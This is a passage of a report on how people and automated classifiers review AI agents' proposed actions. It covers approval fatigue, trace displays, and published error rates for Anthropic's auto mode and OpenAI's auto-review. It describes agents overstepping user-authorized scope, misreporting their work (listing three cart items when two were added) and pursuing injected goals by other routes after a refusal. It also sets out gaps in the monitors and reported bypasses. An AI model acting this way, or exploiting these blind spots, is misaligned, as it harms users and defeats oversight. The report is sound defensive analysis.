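The log worked fairly well for workflows of up to 12 steps, but agents often take many more. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied longer records with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that uses a browser, files and code. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent made its errors without any planted text.

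In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and had the standard trace, which describes every action and includes summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a youth ticket price it could not find, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent put only two items in a shopping cart, but the trace listed three, and the participant believed it.

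The second study tested three shorter summaries on people who had to judge whether a finished answer was correct. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

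Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The invoice agent's process would look reasonable too, since it opened the invoices, wrote a file and emailed the right person. A display that emphasizes the sequence of steps could therefore reassure the reviewer about the action she should refuse.

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the standard one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers per display, two of them wrong. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The researchers do not consider this a meaningful gain. Their averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two additional correct judgments were about answers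 that were right.

People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Those who missed an error were more confident in their mistake with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Both results are imprecise because they come from so few people, and the interval for the time saving includes zero.

The checklist may have caused the extra confidence. The researchers made it by hand from the agent's account, so it showed a green check mark for a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met. In the experiment with the four displays, where every statement was true, people's confidence matched their accuracy best with the ledger. The two results suggest that an organized display makes people more confident in the information it shows, whether or not that information is correct. Hossain and colleagues call for a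 study with deliberately wrong summaries, which would test this directly.

A third display, a structured diagram, improved accuracy much more clearly. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about records of coding agents at work, such as where an error had occurred. The study involved no attacks or approvals. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with a plain log, and took 44 seconds instead of 100. The gain was probably larger because people with a set question know what to look for. A reviewer doesn't usually know whether there is anything to find, but quoting the user's restriction next to the consequence gives her a specific question to answer.

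### A prompt for the invoice errand

The original prompt might look like this:

> **Allow the agent to send an email?**
>
> Send report.csv to the auditor.
>
> Allow | Refuse

A prompt based on the ledger's principles could contain the following text. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Reconcile the supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only." |
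| If you allow this | The auditor will receive 412 individual invoice rows. |
| Exact action | Send one email to the auditor's address, with report.csv attached. |
| Where the file came from | Step 31: the agent opened a note from a vendor. Step 32: the agent copied 412 rows from 30 invoices into report.csv. (Open the file. Open these steps.) |
| Missing evidence | None. The software recorded every step that affected this file. |
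| Refuse | The agent sends nothing. |
| Ask for totals instead | The agent prepares a new file and asks again. |
| Allow once | The agent sends this file to this recipient. |

The instruction and the consequence come first because the reviewer needs to compare them. The consequence describes what the auditor will receive without calling it a violation, as in the ledger. The software has to take the row count from the file itself. A reviewer who wants to check can open the steps without leaving the prompt.

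The prompt also follows *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026), which recommends showing whether evidence is current, stale or missing, and what each available answer will do. It warns against implying that an action is correct because it has passed every check. The sample therefore has no green check marks, and "None" under missing evidence refers only to the record of the file.

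The option to ask for totals comes from a complaint in the first Magentic-UI study, where several participants wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting an action. In the invoice errand, a reviewer who can only approve or refuse must either leak the rows or leave the auditor with nothing. Wang and colleagues note that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, already lets a reviewer edit an action before approving it.

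If the agent had prepared the correct file, the second line would read "The auditor will receive 3 totals calculated from 30 invoices." In the original prompt, the harmful and legitimate requests looked identical, so even a careful reviewer could not tell them apart (d′ = 0). In the revised prompt, they differ in the second line, which she reads just after her own instruction.

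## How fatigue and habit change review

The improved invoice prompt helps only if the reviewer reads its second line. In the experiment with four displays, participants judged 12 proposals each and had no other work to do. Someone who uses an agent all day may answer a hundred approval prompts, nearly all of them harmless, while concentrating on the task. The loss of attention that follows is called *approval fatigue*.

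### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review under these conditions. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run because only the prompt's text had changed.

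Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval: 11.5–15.7%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Tiredness within a session can explain only a small part of the failures, because testers approved the dangerous command about five times in six even early in a session. If everyone had refused at the early rate, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, and about 874 people would still have approved the command.

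Anthropic reported the test in a post announcing that automated review would become the default in Claude Code, so the company had an interest in a low human score. The post doesn't list the commands. It describes the participants as "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison has "paid developers", so it is unclear how many could judge a shell command. They also worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything of theirs. Some may have approved one for that reason, although others may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation.

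Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. The comparison is fair if the vendor chose at random when each tester saw it. But people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the timing or how many testers saw the dangerous prompt late. If 100 did, 5% is five people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

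The dangerous command did not result from planted text or a mistake by the agent. It probably had little to do with the work in progress, which should have made it easier to spot than a disguised attack. Reviewers could therefore catch an even smaller share of real attacks.

Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior. He has doubts about Anthropic's claims about how its automated reviewer handles planted text, and wants independent confirmation of them.

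scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game's author wrote the harmful commands, so none came from a real attack. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as by reading stored credentials.

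The table sets the two results beside those of Yan and of Hossain and colleagues.

| Test | Harmful share of prompts | Origin of the harmful actions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | Text swapped into a prompt | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | Written by the game's author | About 66% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | Scripted overreach | 60% |
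| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | Imitation of an agent misled by planted text | 45% |

People caught far more harmful actions in the three tests where such actions were common. But judging the agent's actions was also the main task in those tests, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study. The game's players had even chosen to look for threats, and their success at catching destructive commands suggests that most of Anthropic's testers would have recognized the danger if they had been looking for it.

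### What approval statistics show

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Even the refusals are weak evidence of attention. Suppose one of 10,000 prompts is harmful. An attentive reviewer refuses it, along with 300 legitimate actions that she would rather handle differently. An inattentive reviewer refuses 300 legitimate actions at random and approves the harmful one. The attentive reviewer's approval rate is 96.99%, and the inattentive reviewer's is 97.00%. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous, because better agents would also raise the approval rate.

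Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign of habit. But Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that when usage data showed experienced users letting Claude Code run without approval more often, Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust".

The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a question. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. It isn't clear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users let nearly any shell command run without a question. 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell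 commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. The 97% excludes all of these users' unreviewed actions.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers who use coding agents said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The overall share was nearly as high among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%), so a company can't assume that its most careful code reviewers also read approval prompts.

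Awareness of the risks was not associated with more careful review either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, an adjustment that matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more. The data are volunteers' self-reports about their general habits, not their responses to harmful actions.

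### Four ways to miss a harmful action

Psychologists have described several causes of missed signals in repetitive checking, and each one calls for a different remedy.

The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection during a long watch. In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that he had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Klein and Feltmate (2025) add in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. These findings predict that people reviewing agents will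 detect less the longer they are on duty, and that their detection will recover after a pause.

The *rare-target effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. One explanation, described in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people learn to stop looking sooner. Another is that giving the common answer becomes a motor habit.

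Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer. The miss rate was much higher in daily work. By the same effect, we should expect a reviewer to miss the largest share of harmful actions where they are rarest, even when she is fresh.

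*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps appearing in the same form. In a 2015 brain-imaging study of computer security warnings, Anderson and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. If reviewers habituate, the number of similar prompts should matter more than the hours worked, and an unfamiliar prompt should get a closer look.

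*Automation complacency* means checking a trusted machine too little, typically while doing other work (reviewed in Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). In the founding experiment (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people did two manual tasks while an automatic system monitored a third. After about 20 minutes, they missed more of the system's failures if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring the system was their only task. These results predict that people will check an agent less when it has a good record, especially if they are busy.

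Some of the survey answers fit that prediction. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate by reviewing the agents' actions more closely. In 48 of the 77 combinations of development activity and action type that Wu and colleagues examined, more autonomy was associated with more approval without close review.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a slower harm, in which people who delegate a task for long enough lose the skill to judge it. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Both arguments extrapolate from research on chatbots and other kinds of automation, and nobody has yet measured either effect in people who approve agents' actions.

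### What the agent data can tell apart

All four mechanisms predict that people will miss a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, and all can explain a decline over a session. But the catch rate was only 17% early in the session, and a vigilance decrement takes time to develop, so it can't account for most of the misses. The other three can act from the first prompt, because people bring their habits and expectations with them.

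Vigilance experiments are also a poor match for reviewing approval prompts because the signal in those experiments is brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, the image stays until the viewer moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen. The vigilance results apply more closely to a person who watches an agent live and has to catch a harmful step as it happens.

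People rejected 39% of plans and 3% of prompts. We would expect this gap if people were habituated to prompts, since plans look different and appear less often, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to attention.

Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for its testers, so we can't tell whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just more inclined to approve. Suppose they started out refusing 3% of harmless prompts, the rate in ordinary use. If that rate stayed constant, their sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.93 early in the session to 0.24 late, which is close to guessing. If it fell to 0.5% by the end, d′ stayed at 0.93 and only their inclination to approve (the criterion, c) changed, rising from about 1.4 to 2.1.

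Klein and Feltmate describe the same dispute in vigilance research. Many studies find that observers become more reluctant over time to report a signal, but evidence that they also become less sensitive is contested. When false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall much further, so growing reluctance can look like declining skill. One proposed explanation for the reluctance is that people adjust how often they report a signal to match how often one appears. If one agent action in 10,000 were harmful, a reviewer who did this would refuse almost nothing.

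*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 code reviews by 400 people, following the same reviewers over months as they judged agents' finished code before it entered public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of the data to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The study involved no attack and did not check how many of the approved changes were faulty.

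Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, and note that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But the agents received updates during those months, and better agents would produce the same difference. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than requests for changes, so comments would drop as approvals rose even if reviewers read as closely as before. The researchers tried to separate experience from calendar time, but for any one reviewer the two increase together. They acknowledge that they can't rule out justified trust. The rise in approvals gives operators a reason to measure the catch rate, but it doesn't prove that the rate has fallen.

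In the game, performance declined over a much shorter period. Players' miss rates fell over the first few commands, then rose toward the end of a run. scalex.dev suggests fatigue as one cause, but players may also have rushed to fit in a few more commands as time ran out.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Mechanism | What should restore detection |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Breaks, interruptions, feedback |
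| Rare-target effect | A higher share of harmful actions among those reviewed |
| Habituation | Fewer prompts, or prompts that look different |
| Automation complacency | Visible failures, and no competing task |

Asking users for approval less often is the best-supported remedy for agents, but most of the evidence is indirect. No experiment described in this report randomly assigned people to see few or many prompts and compared how often they caught problems. The clearest benefit is that people have less reason to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that automatic approval was a contributing factor in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

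However, a filter won't remove the rare-target effect. With one harmful action in 10,000, the 0.4% filter from the earlier example leaves a reviewer with 41 prompts, one of them harmful. That rate, about 2%, is still close to the 1% at which Wolfe's participants missed four times as many targets. The reviewer will have time to read each prompt properly, but she will still expect to find nothing harmful.

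**Plans and batches.** Users approve a plan too early to catch the effects of planted text. Mitchell and colleagues propose batches instead, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This suits edits to files that the user can restore, but not emails or payments, which would have to wait until someone had reviewed the batch. A concrete list of changes may help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected such lists were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny, though they may simply have been more careful people.

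**Varied prompts.** Anderson and colleagues' result supports changing a warning's appearance, but they measured attention to warnings, not decisions about an agent's actions. Random changes of color or layout also give the reviewer no information. Reserving a distinct format for the few actions with serious consequences makes more sense, as long as it appears rarely enough that people don't get used to it.

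The laboratory evidence for breaks is strong. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An operator whose staff review prompts for a whole company should schedule breaks well before the two-hour mark. An ordinary user, who answers prompts between other tasks, has less to gain. In Anthropic's data, even keeping everyone at the early catch rate would have prevented only about 4% of the misses. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but tested neither.

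If two reviewers each independently caught 13.6% of harmful actions, and either could refuse an action, together they would catch 25%. They would also refuse about 6% of legitimate actions if each refused 3%. Real pairs would gain less, because both see the same prompt and share the same expectations. Wolfe and colleagues found that having two people search together did not help them find rare targets. Separate readings may work better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into the images did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Mitchell and colleagues say that a reviewer should not benefit from the approval. That favors giving the second decision to someone with no stake in finishing the task, and the extra work limits second review to the most consequential actions.

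*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies for the rare-target effect, and only one raised detection. In that one, they gave people short bursts in which targets were common and told them after each answer whether it was right. False alarms also rose, so at least part of the gain came from people being more willing to report a target. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not raise detection, which is a reason to doubt that a delay on the "Allow" button would help much.

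A reviewer of agents normally gets no feedback. When she approves a harmful action, the agent may report success, and she may never hear of the damage. An operator could supply feedback through seeded tests, which are harmless imitations of harmful actions mixed into normal work. This feedback may make her more careful only for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, several programmers said they checked later tasks more carefully after seeing the agent fail or learning that they had missed a fault, but the extra care seemed to fade quickly.

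## What an automated reviewer adds

An *automated reviewer* is a model that judges an agent's proposed actions in place of a person or alongside one. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers had approved most of those. It doesn't tire, and its catch rate was the same late in a session as early. But it also makes mistakes, and an operator who wants to keep a person as well needs to know how far its mistakes overlap with the person's.

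### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's automated reviewer is called auto mode. Anthropic describes three routes an action can take:

1. Actions that only read, such as searching files, run at once, and so do actions the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, since the user can inspect and undo them later.
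3. Everything else goes to a *classifier*, a separate language model. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If the answer is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

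In both stages the model follows written rules. It checks the action against a list of things to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user has authorized. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a batch deletion. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task.

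A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If some text looks like planted instructions, the probe adds a warning and a reminder of what the user asked for, but it doesn't block anything. To do harm, planted text therefore has to mislead the agent despite the probe, and the agent must then propose an action that the classifier accepts.

### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the results of those calls and the agent's own prose from its input. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a project file of standing instructions. This is a possible gap because someone other than the user may have written the file in a shared project.

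Hiding tool results from the classifier keeps planted text from influencing it directly. If text in a file leads the agent to try to send credentials to an outside address, the classifier can block the action without seeing the file, because the user didn't ask for credentials to go there. Hiding the agent's prose stops the agent from arguing for its own actions. Anthropic also found that the classifier caught less overreach when it saw the prose and the results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

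The drawback is that the classifier can't always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. In the invoice errand, the classifier would have the user's words, "summary totals only", and the proposed email. If the agent had typed the raw rows into report.csv itself, they would appear in an earlier tool call, and the classifier could notice the conflict. If a script had copied them, the classifier would see only the command that ran the script.

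Anthropic warns that the classifier rereads the user's restrictions from the conversation each time, so it loses a restriction if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. A fixed "deny" rule doesn't have this weakness.

Anthropic has since restored some context without requiring the classifier to read text from outside. Ordinary software now checks whether code is about to go to a public repository and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work, then passes the results to the classifier.

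### Error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions. The two stages are the 8.5% and 0.4% filters from the earlier calculation.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

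On the overreach cases, adding the second stage raises sensitivity (d′) from about 2.9 to 3.6. It also raises the criterion (c) from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the complete system approves much more readily than the fast filter and misses more overreach.

The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only overreach that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. Overreach that nobody noticed may be harder to catch. The agents overreached on their own, and Anthropic generated the data thefts, so neither figure measures the miss rate for planted text.

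In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorized it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

The results that Anthropic published in August come from other sets of actions, so they can't show whether the 17% has improved.

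### A person and the classifier together

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, and that the testers refused 6 of the commands it had allowed.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

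If the software blocks a command when either the classifier or the human tester objects, it stops 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If it blocks a command only when both object, it stops 137 (13.0%). Letting a person overrule every block has the same effect as the second rule, if that person reviews as the testers did.

The testers were a weak backup for the classifier, catching 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of 6, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. Presumably some harmful commands were hard for both to recognize. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few could account for most of the overlap.

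If one action in 10,000 is harmful and people review as the testers did, someone who answers every prompt would read about 1.8 million prompts for each harmful action she catches that the classifier misses.

The testers had no hint that a command was suspect. A person who saw only the actions that the classifier had flagged would have far fewer to read and a reason to examine each one closely. She might do much better, though in Yan's experiment people blocked no more overreach when a model had chosen their questions. Even if she does, the power to overrule blocks can only lower the catch rate, which fell from 89% to 68% in the earlier example of the monitor and the ledger. She can allow legitimate actions that the classifier blocked by mistake, but at a 0.4% false alarm rate there are few of them.

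A person can raise the catch rate only by reviewing actions that the classifier would allow. There are too many of these to review unless a consequence rule narrows them to the few that matter.

### Anthropic's other evidence

The comparison closest to real use covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

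Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if auto mode's blocked attempts led to more flags, the extra harmless sessions would make its percentage look smaller. The figures are consistent with a real benefit but can't establish its size.

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started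 at 12%, it fell to about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false alarms.

The third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is the only one of the three that measured planted text from start to finish. Each model faced each of the 72 scenarios ten times. The attacks would have led to irreversible harm such as data theft or fraud.

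| Model | Success rate with checks off | Success rate with automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is very weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer. Their average of 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is also compatible with a weakness in about 4% of similar scenarios. The second row is better evidence that an automated reviewer helps, because Codex's reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may be out of date.

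Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than against auto mode, and did not adapt them during the test. A real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. Willison (2026) recounts in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past auto mode with Opus 5. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the reported success rates of 60–80% are based on batches of five runs. Willison later accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed planted instructions.

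### Independent tests

Three research groups outside Anthropic have tested auto mode on harder or stranger cases than those in ordinary use, and all three found larger gaps.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ambiguous consent, the weakness Anthropic had itself identified. It used 128 software maintenance requests that made the goal clear but not the permitted scope or risk. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Any harm came from the agent's overreach, not from planted text. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorized actions.

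Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions among the 160 it judged, and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. That gives a d′ of about zero, meaning it distinguished the two no better than chance.

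Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts the 17%, because they chose requests that real users would make less often. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic's later changes. Still, only the user can supply a permission that her request left out, so an unclear request is the best reason to ask her.

A classifier that sees only text can miss harm inside a program that the command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approval step in a simpler test setup. On another benchmark of 682 tasks, which included planted instructions, agents' mistakes and dangerous requests, the corresponding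 figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

These percentages aren't error rates for the product people use, because the classifier ran on a small OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's. The researchers were also promoting their own system, Caper. The comparison with Caper is still informative because they ran it inside Claude Code with the same models. Caper first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, with no network access, and gives the approving model a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to reach. If the model rejects the command, the software restores the earlier state. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the other benchmark.

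More suspicion would not have had the same effect. In the researchers' own test setup, their approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without a report and 1.0% with one. The two commands looked identical, as the two invoice emails did in the original approval prompt, but their consequences differed. But Caper can't undo anything that has left the sealed copy, and a program that waits before doing harm could pass its single trial run. Willison raised a similar worry about auto mode in August, doubting that any version of it could stop a malicious package that the agent had a plausible reason to run.

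The third test measured what actions auto mode would allow if an agent proposed them. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of actions that AgentDojo's 97 tasks didn't need. They instructed the agent to propose each action, without using planted text, and recorded whether auto mode allowed it. They gave the most harmful actions, such as paying a stranger, 27 times the weight of an unnecessary read.

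By that measure, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded actions. Four research systems, including CaMeL, allowed between 8% and 13%. A list of the tools each task requires, with no check on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36%. The researchers could score auto mode on 581 of the benchmark's 609 attacks, and it would have permitted every step of 74. The agent would first have to fall for those attacks, so this isn't an attack success rate.

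However, auto mode refused only 1–3% of the legitimate actions it judged, while CaMeL refused about a third of the same actions. Auto mode's criterion is set to let work continue, which explains both its low false alarm rate and its permissiveness. The test may somewhat overstate or understate auto mode's performance, because the classifier had no record of earlier steps and the count excluded actions that the agent declined to propose. When Sharma and colleagues put their instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed everything, which shows how heavily it weighs apparent consent.

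### OpenAI's reviewer

The reviewer in Codex has a narrower job, since Codex asks for permission only to leave its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes, from the user to a second agent.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have needed the user's approval under manual review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

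The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses weren't serious. The 99.3% looks optimistic compared with Trajectory Labs' result, where 5.83% of attacks still succeeded against a newer model with the reviewer on. The two tests differ in many ways, but the reviewer doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, so its catch rate can't be that of the whole system. Trębacz and colleagues also say that testers misled the reviewer and that it doesn't guarantee security.

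### Decisions that stay with people

Neither company presents its reviewer as a replacement for careful human review. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who examines every action. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Auto mode is designed to ask a person about some actions. Anthropic lists actions that the user or the organization has marked "ask", the use of tools whose makers require the user's consent, and the first attempt to read files outside the working folders. Auto mode also returns to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run. A user can clear many blocks by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous,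 so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. For other blocks, including those on sending secrets outside, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Companies that rely on auto mode have added exceptions. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three companies that Anthropic had selected as success stories. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every call by hand when the agent touches production systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reads each review of a colleague's code before the agent sends it. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Under this rule, the invoice agent would have had to ask before it wrote to the auditor, whichever file it had attached.

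## What to do after an action is refused or a harmful one gets through

Suppose the user refuses to let the agent email the raw invoice rows. The auditor receives nothing, but little else has changed. The vendor's note is still in the text the model reads before each step, report.csv is still in the user's folder, and the agent still has an unfinished task and a working email account.

### What a refusal leaves in place

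After a refusal, agents often look for another way to finish the task. This is useful if the first attempt was just clumsy. But if the goal came from planted text, the agent may pursue the same goal another way, such as by sending a shared link instead of an attachment.

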